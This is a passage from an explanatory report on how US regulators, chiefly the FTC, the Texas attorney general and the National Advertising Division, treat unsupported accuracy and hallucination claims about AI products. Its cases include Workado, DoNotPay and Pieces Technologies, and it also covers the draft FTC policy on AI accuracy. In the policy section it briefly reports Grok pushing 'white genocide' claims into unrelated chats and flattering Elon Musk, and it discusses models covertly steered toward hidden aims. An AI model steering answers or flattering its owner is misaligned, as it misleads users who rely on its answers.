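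Seven months earlier, when the FTC (2025) described its order against the legal chatbot DoNotPay, it mentioned quality and quantity but not "timeliness". The FTC has not explained the addition or said how long a test stays valid, but a timeliness requirement suits products whose underlying models keep changing.

Workado must also judge its evidence "in light of the entire body" of relevant and reliable evidence, so it could not quote the students' best score again and ignore the others. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must keep any tests or customer complaints that cast doubt on that claim.

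The most useful part of the order for other sellers is probably the list of test records that Workado must keep. These include:

- the test data, its sources and the mix of categories in it;
- the reasons for choosing the methods and measures;
- any steps taken to keep training data out of the test;
- the reasons why the test data suits the product's expected uses;
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong verdicts for each category.

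The fourth item addresses the main fault in the 98.3% claim, which is that accuracy on research abstracts is a poor guide to accuracy on marketing copy. A confusion matrix would also have shown that the model missed almost half of the AI-written texts. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that standards of evidence for AI performance were still developing. The list shows which questions the FTC's lawyers would ask about a test, but it does not set a pass mark or a sample size.

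Buyers have no right to see any of this. The FTC's published summary of the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), describes a duty to post a statement about the evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. But neither the proposed order, in the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), nor the final order contains that duty. Both orders refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence" that appears in neither, which suggests that someone removed it from a draft and missed the reference. The summary states that it does not modify the order, so Workado has no duty to post the statement.

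Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require more of Workado. EPIC (2025), a privacy research centre in Washington, wanted independent tests before the company made any further claims, because ordinary buyers cannot test an AI product themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made the same request and also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC refused both groups, replying that substantiation "can include independent testing" but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint.

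The FTC's position has some merit, since independent testing costs money and outsiders had already tested this model honestly. Workado used one of their results for a purpose it did not fit. But a tester hired to examine the product on customers' own texts would probably have found the mismatch. Buyers still have to trust Workado's next accuracy figure unless the FTC asks for the records, which the company must produce within ten days.

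Workado also had to email its subscribers a notice worded by the FTC, including the sentence "We've stopped making those claims." The notice offers no refund, and the FTC turned down a request to tell customers they could cancel. The order lasts 20 years, and Workado must file compliance reports for the first four. FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company.

### Other claims without tests

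DoNotPay also resembles a reliability tool in that it built its service partly on ChatGPT, through OpenAI's API. It called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and charged $36 every two months for letters, contracts and small-claims filings.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer. Its staff had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so.

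DoNotPay's chatbot could produce crude results. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault gave it a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page demand letter containing that phrase. DoNotPay also displayed a quotation that compared its robot favourably with human lawyers, and credited it to the *Los Angeles Times*. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

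In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to approve the final order, which required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. One commenter asked the FTC to require audits of both the service and the AI developer behind it, but the FTC declined.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to equipment manufacturers and other businesses. It claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had no tests to support either claim. It had submitted its software to NIST, whose published results contradicted the advertising. In December 2023 the software was not among the 100 best programs at recognising when two pictures showed the same person, and its error rates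 differed by sex and region of birth. The company had also trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, though it advertised "millions of faces".

The NIST results made this case easier than most. When an outside body tests many products in the same way, the FTC can show that a comparative claim is false without relying on the seller's lack of evidence. Sellers of reliability tools seldom face such a test, and those in the Vals AI comparison of legal products could withdraw before publication. The FTC announced a final order that allows IntelliVision to make claims about accuracy or bias only if it has competent and reliable testing, and the agency reported no payment.

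Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote separately that because IntelliVision had not defined "bias", it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of the word, including equal error rates for every group. He declined to say that unbiased software must have equal error rates, since people disagree about what bias means. By the same reasoning, a seller that writes "hallucination-free" without a definition would have to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of that term.

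Evolv, which sells AI-based weapon scanners to schools and other venues, settled with the FTC in November 2024. It had claimed that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in schools, including a knife that a student later used in a stabbing, and set off alarms for harmless items. The settlement barred misleading claims about detection and let certain schools cancel their contracts, but did not require a payment.

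### Businesses as buyers

Seven of the eight most recent AI-washing cases as of May 2026 concerned claims made to other businesses, according to DLA Piper, so the FTC could also act on behalf of a law firm or hospital that bought a reliability tool.

The customers in the "Active Listening" case were small businesses. On 27 August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group to pay $880,000 and two smaller firms to pay $25,000 each. The agency planned to use the money to compensate Cox's customers.

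Air AI sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer-service staff, along with coaching and licences to resell its services. The FTC alleged that some buyers, many of them small-business owners, lost as much as $250,000. The company had told them they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and had promised refunds that it rarely paid. The case was mostly about earnings and refunds, but the FTC also accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services worked.

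A third case concerned Growth Cave's claim that its AI software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, arrange appointments and enter messages to customers by hand. The settlement bars false claims that AI will make a product more effective or efficient. If the FTC used the same wording against a reliability tool, it would be broad enough to cover a promise of better answers.

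Most of these buyers were small and could do little to check the claims. The FTC might be less protective of a bank with its own engineers, because it asks how a reasonable member of the target audience would read a claim. But IntelliVision's customers included large companies that built its software into their own products, and the FTC still challenged its claims.

### Why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

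In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the agency withdrew its order against Rytr, the AI writing service that could generate product reviews. As DiResta explains, the FTC concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of the law, and that the order therefore burdened innovation without benefiting the public.

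The legal reason is stronger than the economic one. It is debatable whether the order was much of a burden, because it had barred Rytr only from offering or promoting a service for generating reviews. Rytr could still sell its other writing tools.

The distinction is between what users might do with a tool and what its seller says about it. The FTC voted 3–0 to finalise the Workado order a month after the Action Plan appeared, so the new policy evidently left room for cases about accuracy claims. In December 2025, the month of the Rytr decision, Ferguson said AI companies' representations were not infrequently "wildly inaccurate", according to DLA Piper. Julia Solomon Ensor, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told CFO Dive that the decision was "not a free pass for false or deceptive claims".

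This means that an occasional wrong answer does not by itself make a reliability tool unlawful, a view the FTC also takes in a draft policy of July 2026. Rytr's defence would not help a seller that promises to eliminate wrong answers, because that promise is the seller's own claim.

### How much sellers pay

The sums in these cases vary widely and bear little relation to how inaccurate the claims were.

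| Case | Main claim | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98% accuracy in detecting AI text | None |
| DoNotPay | Works like a human lawyer | $193,000 |
| IntelliVision | Among the most accurate, with zero bias | None |
| Evolv | Detects weapons, ignores harmless items | None, but some schools could cancel |
| Air AI | Large earnings, guaranteed refunds | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
| Active Listening | Advertising based on overheard conversations | $930,000 from three companies |

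One reason is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. For decades, the FTC had gone straight to federal court to recover money for consumers under a section of its statute that mentions only injunctions. The Court held unanimously that this section does not authorise monetary relief, so the FTC can still use it to stop a deceptive advertisement but not to get refunds.

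The FTC still has two main ways to get refunds. If a seller has broken one of the agency's specific rules, the FTC can sue for money immediately. It accused Air AI of violating its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, which is partly why that case could produce an $18 million judgment. No such rule covers AI accuracy in general, so a seller that has only made an unsupported accuracy claim has normally violated just Section 5. In that case, the FTC must take the second, much slower route. It has to win a final order in its own administrative proceeding, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

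That last requirement could protect a careless seller. Someone who copied a benchmark score without understanding it has broken the substantiation rule but may not have acted dishonestly. A seller can also agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay and the Active Listening companies did, but it has less reason to agree when the FTC would have to litigate twice to make it pay.

A large judgment may produce little money. Air AI took roughly $19 million from its customers, according to the FTC's complaint, but the settlement suspended most of the judgment because the company and its owners could not pay. They will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reported, or about 26 cents for every $100 that customers lost. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities, which may do more good than the payment by protecting future customers.

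A company usually faces no fine for a first offence under Section 5 alone, but violating an FTC order can lead to large penalties. Each violation of the Workado order could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, and a company that keeps publishing a false figure may commit many violations. Workado advertised its figure for well over a year, and the FTC issued the final order 14 months after the advertising stopped.

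These limits may help explain why the FTC has not acted against a reliability tool. A browser plugin with 22 users has harmed few people and has little money to return, and the large legal publishers had dropped or softened their boldest promises by 2025. The FTC would be more likely to act against a company that has many paying customers and advertises a specific figure, such as "99% accurate", without having tested the product it sells.

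## Is a wrong answer itself a deception?

A seller is not liable for deception just because its AI tool gives a wrong answer, but it can be liable for promising that the tool will never give one. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on 1 July 2026, takes the first position. It mainly targets companies that secretly design AI systems to pursue an aim other than accuracy, especially a political one. That matters for reliability tools because a prompt layer is also a way of steering a model.

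The proposal carries out a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and took public comments until 31 July.

### The FTC's argument

According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC starts its argument by quoting marketing from three developers, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency concludes that AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that they design their systems to give the best answer that technology and resources allow.

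The FTC next argues that consumers believe this. They ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and the FTC cites a Forbes column as evidence that they seldom check the answers. (Accounts differ on whether the figure is over 90% of users or over 90% of the time.) If a company then steers answers towards an aim that users did not ask for and would not expect, the FTC considers this likely to be a material misrepresentation. Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the harm is that users may rely on answers that are worse by design. The company's motive makes no difference, even if it was trying to obey a state law.

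The FTC accepts that AI systems usually balance several aims, and it lets a company pursue an aim users don't expect if the company tells them. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that errors resulting from the limits of the technology generally do not raise the same concern. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, criticizes the draft but wants the FTC to keep and expand this exception. He calls it "a sensible limiting principle" in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). The technology policy group TechFreedom hosts the comment on its website, but Sayyed filed it in a personal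 capacity.

There is a good case for treating hidden steering more severely than error, because people can look up a date they doubt but may never notice that all the answers they get lean slightly the same way. Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers had materially different objectives. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington research institute, opens with a similar concern, that the integrity of AI systems "becomes a consumer protection issue" as more people get their information through them.

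The draft's opponents provided some of the best evidence that steering happens. In a joint comment, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) described updates after which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and gave Elon Musk lavish, unrealistic praise. They asked why the FTC had never investigated xAI. The FTC's own evidence is weaker. Sayyed found that the agency's only support for its suggestion that developers secretly train models to distort facts was one news story about an employee's remarks, which is less evidence than it would accept from an advertiser.

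### Errors and promises of no errors

The exception for errors depends on what the company has promised. In a passage that Sayyed quotes, the FTC writes that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". A developer that promises only to aim for accuracy has not broken its promise when the model gets something wrong. A seller that advertises that its tool "eliminates hallucinations" has promised a result, so this reasoning does not protect it.

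The FTC does not apply the draft to reliability tools, so this is an inference, though one based on settled law. Sayyed writes that traditional deception analysis applies "without modification" when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about its AI without substantiation.

Suppose two sellers build legal research tools on the same underlying model, and both tools give a lawyer the same wrong filing deadline. One seller advertised that its tool "made half as many errors as the model alone in our March test", and it has the test to support the claim. The other advertised that its tool "never gets the law wrong". Only the second seller has a problem with its advertising, and the problem began when it published the claim without evidence, before any customer asked a question. Public Knowledge and its partners point out that a company can also use false claims to sell a system whose answers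 are true.

Deciding which errors count as technical is harder. A seller may choose an older model because it is cheaper, knowing that it makes more mistakes. The FTC's version of the implied promise allows for "resource constraints", so this choice alone would probably not count as steering. But if the seller advertises that it "checks every claim against sources" and turns the check off for long answers to save money, the advertisement is false whatever the reason for the errors.

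Some errors also come from the instructions rather than the underlying technology, as when the Mythos protocol makes ChatGPT deny that it can look up recent events. But this rule seems to be a clumsy attempt at accuracy, and users can read it before they paste it in, so it is hard to see a hidden aim. The protocol's unsupported claim about how many errors it prevents is much more vulnerable to a charge of deception.

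### When a prompt layer has another aim

Developers and the companies that build on their models often use a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Public Knowledge and its partners write that a system prompt "by definition" steers outputs towards certain objectives. A prompt layer does the same from outside the developer's company.

The FTC's marketing examples come from large developers, and we can only infer whether its theory would cover a small seller's prompt. The FTC describes the draft as covering companies that "market" AI systems, which could include companies that don't train them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies "developing or deploying" AI to consider whether their public statements about accuracy match what the model is designed to optimise.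 A seller of prompts should probably do the same.

Most anti-hallucination prompts would pass, because they are written to do what the buyer paid for. Telling a model to admit uncertainty changes its answers, but few buyers would be surprised by that.

But suppose the seller of the $10 prompt layer advertises "more truthful answers" and includes an instruction to prefer articles from a publisher that pays it. A customer asks which of two blood-pressure monitors is more accurate, and the model relies on the publisher's sponsored review. Every sentence may match its cited source, so a checker would find nothing wrong. The theory would probably cover this, since Inside Privacy describes it as applying to "ideological or other objectives". But the FTC probably wouldn't need a new theory, because hiding the payment while advertising truthfulness looks like an ordinary misleading omission.

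Other instructions are less clear-cut. A seller who thinks customers dislike hedging might tell the model never to express doubt, but buyers would not expect a product sold for accuracy to put customer satisfaction first. A seller can more easily defend an instruction to keep answers short as a way to reduce what it pays the developer, unless it knows that the short answers leave out important warnings.

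A seller may also pass on steering it doesn't know about. If the developer has tuned the underlying model to favour the developer's own products, a seller who advertises "unbiased answers" cannot discover this by reading its own prompt. Ignorance would be a weak defence, as it is when a seller repeats someone else's accuracy figure. The seller would be safer describing only what its own instructions do.

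Buyers could judge these aims for themselves if they could read the prompt. Users of a free protocol can read it, but hosted services normally hide their instructions. Public Knowledge and its partners suggest that a law requiring companies to disclose system prompts might survive a free-speech challenge, because the text already exists and nobody would have to profess a belief. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. But a seller whose whole product is 752 tokens of instructions would give the product away by publishing them. The seller could publish a summary of its aims instead, but buyers would have to trust the summary. Even the full text would show only the seller's instructions, which models do not always follow.

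### Who decides what is accurate?

Many objections to the draft concern the word "accuracy". Public Knowledge and its partners accept that the word has a clear meaning for software that classifies medical cases with known answers, and for individual facts in a chatbot's reply. They argue that it has no clear meaning for a language model's behaviour as a whole, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's ranking is "accurate". After the first stage of training, developers have to choose which kinds of answer to reward, so there is no neutral version of the model to restore. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, makes a similar criticism and attributes the draft to a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how AI systems are built.

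Sayyed proposes a narrower test. Advice about a marriage can take many defensible forms, so he would apply the theory only to things that can be verified, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. The theory would lose little of its reach over reliability tools, since many of their sellers promise exactly these things.

Critics also doubt that the FTC has shown what consumers expect. The media advocacy group Free Press (2026) stressed that the agency must still prove a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers. Sayyed writes that the figure on fact-checking may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't establish what they believe about how developers train it. He regards slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery and wants surveys or similar evidence before the FTC reads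 a specific promise into them. Consumer expectations are easier to establish for a reliability tool advertised as "99% accurate", because the seller has made the promise explicitly.

The free-speech objection is that choosing how a model answers resembles editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Public Knowledge and its partners ask readers to imagine the FTC telling newspapers that they have promised the truth. Any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim would then have to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They do not think disclosure solves the problem. The government can often require businesses to state plain facts, but here a company would have to say that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which it may sincerely deny.

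They and Sayyed also object that the FTC's examples all point in one political direction. For example, the draft criticises steering for the sake of "equity" but exempts some safety refusals, which also deny users what they asked for. A later commission could use the same power against what models say about vaccines or climate science. The three groups also do not trust the present administration to judge truth neutrally, citing its statements disputing the 2020 election result.

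Courts have not settled how far *Moody* applies to AI, and Sayyed notes that Justice Barrett raised the question without answering it. The objection seems strong wherever the FTC would have to decide which answer to a contested question is correct, but it is much weaker when the FTC challenges a false statement about a product. The three groups themselves call the FTC's cases against companies such as Workado and DoNotPay "meaningful consumer protection work", and they suggest that benchmarks could substantiate claims developers already choose to make. Even if a court rejected the steering theory, a seller would still need proof to advertise a product as "hallucination-free".

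### The conflict with state law

The FTC names one state law, Colorado's revised AI act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It argues that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could push developers to distort accurate outputs to make results more even across groups. It also argues that a state cannot require a company to deceive its customers, so federal law preempts, or overrides, the state law where the two conflict.

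Consumer and civil-rights groups reject this account. Public Knowledge and its partners write that the revised act mainly requires documentation from developers and notices to people affected by automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that removing bias deceives anyone. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue that obeying such laws is not deceptive, and that the FTC is trying to do by policy statement what Congress has failed to do by legislation.

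Sayyed's reply uses the FTC's own reasoning. If a company adjusts a tool that ranks job applicants in order to comply with Colorado law, and prominently tells users what it changed, it has obeyed the state. By the FTC's account, the disclosure has also corrected users' expectations, so nobody is deceived. This argument seems right. To show that a company could not obey both state and federal law, the FTC would need to identify a state law that forbids the disclosure or makes it useless. Its critics say it has not identified any state law that requires deception.

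Most legal research tools and fact-checking plugins probably fall outside the Colorado act, which excludes systems not intended for consequential decisions. A checker that a bank uses when approving mortgages might be covered.

### Has the FTC adopted the policy?

On 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed, the FTC's entry in the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed. It is unclear whether the agency has since adopted, changed or dropped it. When the FTC announced the draft, Ferguson said that the comments would help it to "formulate a final policy", so the agency evidently meant to finalize the statement.

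Adopting the policy statement would change less than the dispute might suggest. The law firm BCLP writes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. In a final version, the FTC would tell companies how it intends to read Section 5, but the statement would create no new duties, and judges would interpret the statute themselves. Sayyed argues that the FTC would have to make a formal rule, with hearings and court review, to bind the whole industry.

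The draft may still influence companies in the meantime, since an investigation is expensive even for a company that expects to win. A cautious seller of a prompt layer could, at little expense, review its instructions and remove or disclose any aim that customers would not expect. Advertising an untested accuracy figure would still be just as risky, whatever the FTC does with this proposal.

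## Who else in the United States can challenge a claim?

Besides the FTC, state attorneys general can challenge an unsupported accuracy claim under their own consumer laws, the advertising industry can act through its watchdog, and competitors and investors can go to court. The case most relevant to promises of fewer hallucinations is from Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000.

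### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces sells software that reads hospital patients' electronic records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment for doctors, nurses and case managers. It built the product partly on Amazon's AI services. By the time of the settlement the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

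In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary and a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Later that year, Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems* reported the company's figure as "under 0.001%", or one in 100,000. The advertised rate had improved a hundredfold in less than five months. The improvement may be real, since the chief executive had said that the rate was "improving rapidly". But Pieces had also written the earlier rate as "<.001", without a percent sign, and a hospital manager could easily have mistaken the two figures for the same rate. Over 5.4 million summaries, the first rate allows up to 5,400 severe errors and the second up to 54.

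Supporting the lower rate would take about 300,000 checked cases. Pieces had written enough summaries for that but did not say how many had been checked. In the August announcement, an executive at one hospital cited how few edits clinicians made, which is weaker evidence. The first million summaries covered only about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each, so one misread record could have produced several related errors.

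At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces Technologies their patients' data in real time, according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024). The Attorney General did not name them. The company's *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* had listed Houston Methodist, Children's Health System, Texas Health Resources and Parkland among the health systems it worked with, though these may not be the same four. Children's Health was also a prominent investor in a $25 million funding round that Pieces announced about a week before the settlement, which would have mattered to a buyer asking the hospital system for a reference.

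Paxton alleged that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. He did not publish a rate he thought was correct or explain how his investigators had tested the company's figures. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement in his press release. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal, in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that the agreement dealt only with how the company reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products.

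Part of the dispute is about definitions. Pieces used "hallucination" for incorrect or misleading outputs and sorted them by severity under a system it called "independently developed." That could mean that outsiders designed the system, but it probably means that Pieces designed it alone, because the company also said that it had been working on such a system and that the industry had no common one. A rate of one in 100,000 is an extraordinary claim if "severe" means any error that could change a patient's treatment, but not a very bold one if it means an error likely to kill a patient.

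### What Pieces agreed to

For five years, Pieces must clearly and conspicuously define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used to train the product, what the product is for, and any known or reasonably knowable risks to patients and staff. The customer documents must also cover uses that make errors or injuries more likely. Pieces paid nothing, and the company says the state can cancel the agreement after one year if Pieces asks.

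The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which under Texas law is not an admission of a violation. But if a company breaks such an assurance, the breach counts as initial evidence that it has violated the state's consumer law, which would make the next case easier for the state to win.

In one respect, these terms help buyers more than the FTC's order against Workado, which requires the company to keep detailed test records but not to show them to customers. A hospital that knows what Pieces counts as severe can judge whether the definition fits its own patients. But disclosing a definition and a method does not ensure that the test is good, and Paxton did not require Pieces to hire an outside tester.

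No court examined the figure and nobody confirmed it, so the settlement doesn't show whether the software made severe errors more often than Pieces advertised. The case is more useful as evidence of what an ordinary consumer law can reach. Texas used one against a company that sells to other organisations, as Hogan Lovells notes in the title of *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health*. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* described the settlement as the first by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software, and as a reminder that states can act without new legislation.

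Texas's consumer law lets individuals and small businesses sue, but it excludes businesses with assets of $25 million or more. A big hospital group therefore has to rely on the attorney general, other kinds of lawsuit or its contract. Pieces said in 2023 that it guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract, but a hospital could enforce such a guarantee only if someone found and counted the severe errors.

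No state appears to have announced another settlement over a stated hallucination rate since then. States have pursued AI companies over other matters. In August 2025, for example, Paxton opened an inquiry into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots presented as mental-health tools. The inquiry concerned what the chatbots seemed qualified to do, not how often they were wrong. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and built its software into a product called SmarterNotes.

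### The advertising industry's watchdog

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, reviews national advertising in the United States on the industry's behalf. NAD can open a case itself, and competitors can bring one. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026) describes a case that the baby-monitor company Owlet brought against its rival Nanit. The advertiser has to show that it had a reasonable basis for its claims, so the challenger doesn't need to prove them false.

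NAD cannot fine anyone or order refunds, and companies take part voluntarily. But if a company refuses to cooperate, NAD can refer it to the FTC, and most advertisers would rather change their wording than risk a federal investigation.

So far NAD has examined only a few AI products. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* quotes NAD's annual report, which describes AI as a growing part of its monitoring. In May 2026 NAD asked about a camera that Kami Vision advertised as detecting falls with very high accuracy. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) counts this as NAD's fourth AI inquiry in 12 months. Kami Vision agreed to drop the claims permanently, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026), so NAD never decided whether they were true.

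These products are useful comparisons, even though none of them makes a chatbot more truthful, because their sellers advertise how often an AI system is right and NAD looked at the tests behind the claims.

### SafelyYou's "over 99% accuracy"

SafelyYou sells cameras and software that detect falls in assisted-living and memory-care homes. NAD opened the case on its own initiative. It accepted three claims as they stood and asked SafelyYou to change or drop the other three (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported*, 2026).

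| Claim | What NAD decided |
|---|---|
| Staff receive an alert "within seconds" | Supported |
| One false alarm per sensor every two years | Supported |
| "Proven" to cut falls by 40% and related emergency visits by 80% "in the senior living communities we serve" | Supported |
| Detects falls with "over 99% accuracy" | Supported, but SafelyYou should disclose that the figure comes from a single study |
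| "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care" | Not supported without qualification |
| "Industry-leading capabilities and reliability" | Not supported; SafelyYou should drop it |

The accuracy and false-alarm claims are more informative together than alone. A system could catch every fall by sounding an alarm every minute, but the claimed false-alarm rate rules that out. At that rate, a home with 50 sensors should expect about 25 false alarms a year, or one a fortnight, which staff can probably manage. Sellers of AI checkers seldom publish both error rates.

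The disclosure that NAD wanted is fairly modest. In September 2026, SafelyYou still advertised "over 99% accuracy" on its website, with a footnote to a journal article from July 2019. A careful reader can find the study, but may not realise that it is the only one. If SafelyYou has changed its software since 2019, a buyer would also want to know whether anyone has repeated the test on the current version.

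The "proven" claim failed even though SafelyYou submitted five years of data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. SafelyYou had acknowledged in its own report that "no causal attribution" was possible. Caregivers had used the system's information to change how they looked after residents, and the studies did not separate the AI's effect from that of those changes, as Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains.

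A seller of a citation checker could run into the same problem. Suppose a law firm buys the checker and, in the same month, orders its junior lawyers to open every case they cite. False citations fall by 60%. The seller can truthfully report the drop, but it cannot say that the checker caused it, because the new order alone might have produced the same drop. To test the checker's effect, the firm could give the order to all of its teams and the checker to a randomly chosen half.

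It is harder to see why the 40% and 80% claims survived, since "proven to reduce" also suggests cause and effect. Kilpatrick Townsend attributes the result to the words "in the senior living communities we serve", which limit the claim to homes that use the product. Readers can learn from those words where falls declined, but not why. Perhaps NAD thought that a home buys the cameras and the changes in care together, so a figure for their combined effect is fair. Even so, a seller of reliability tools would be unwise to assume that limiting a claim to its own customers justifies the word "proven".

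The "industry-leading" claim failed because SafelyYou had no reliable comparison with competitors. The phrase alone might count as puffery, but SafelyYou applied it to "capabilities and reliability", which customers can compare. SafelyYou said it would comply with all of the recommendations.

### What testing NAD wanted from two baby-product companies

NAD's decisions on two baby products show more clearly what it considers an adequate test. In both cases, a company advertised AI that another firm had supplied, as sellers of reliability tools usually do.

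Horizon Brands sold a baby monitor with an AI chip made by Kneron. The company claimed that the monitor could recognise laughing and crying and alert parents when a baby stood up or left a set area. BBB National Programs (2025) reported that the company's video demonstrations and internal tests showed average accuracy of about 89% for laughter, 78% for crying and 90% for detecting when a baby left the set area.

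NAD accepted that the monitor was "AI-powered" but found the testing too limited to support the claims about emotions. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* reports that NAD mentioned a small sample and seemed troubled that it had not seen how Horizon tested the motion alerts. The technology also worked only when the baby was in the picture and the right distance from the camera. Horizon offered to disclose these limits, but NAD wanted them stated clearly and conspicuously, which Kelley Drye took to mean in or near the claim itself.

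NAD also told Horizon to stop suggesting that the monitor could "ensure" a baby's safety so that parents could "rest easy". An alert gives parents information to act on, but a parent who relies on it completely may stop checking the cot. The makers of answer checkers create the same risk when they promise lawyers "zero margin for error".

Dorel did better with its claim about a bassinet that classifies a baby's cries. It advertised that its CryAssist technology, developed by the Swiss company Zoundream, would tell parents whether their child "might be" sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry. NAD found the claim supported after Dorel submitted peer-reviewed research on the underlying AI model and evidence of how the technology performed in Dorel's own devices (BBB National Programs, *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel's AI-Related Claims Supported*, 2026).

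The decision contains NAD's clearest account of what it looks for, quoted in Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims*. NAD examines the model's training data, then tests of the model on new data, and finally whether the same model works in the product on sale. Dorel's evidence put the model's accuracy at about 92%, in line with the 89–94% in earlier research, and the model remained that accurate once the technology was in the bassinet.

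Dorel could connect the published research to the device that parents would buy, while Horizon's tests left doubts about both the sample and the method. A less important difference was the wording, since "might be" promises less than an unqualified claim to detect crying. The outcomes therefore don't show that 92% passes and 89% fails.

For a reliability tool, the last part of NAD's approach would probably matter most, because a developer's benchmark score covers only the underlying model. The first part would be harder to satisfy, because large language model developers rarely tell customers exactly what training data they used. NAD has not said how it would treat a seller who cannot describe that data. It might reasonably accept a strong test of the finished product instead, if the questions were too new to be in the training data.

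Published research is also less dependable than it used to be. Kilpatrick Townsend cites an estimate by Zhao, Wang and colleagues that in 2025 alone, papers in four major databases gained 146,932 references that language models had invented. A false reference does not make a paper's own measurements wrong, but a seller who relies on a literature review should look up the studies it lists, because some may not exist.

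Another limitation for buyers is that only subscribers can read NAD's full decisions, though anyone can read the summaries. Advertisers also may not use NAD's press releases for promotion, so a seller that wins a case can't post the announcement on its website as a mark of approval.

### Lawsuits by competitors

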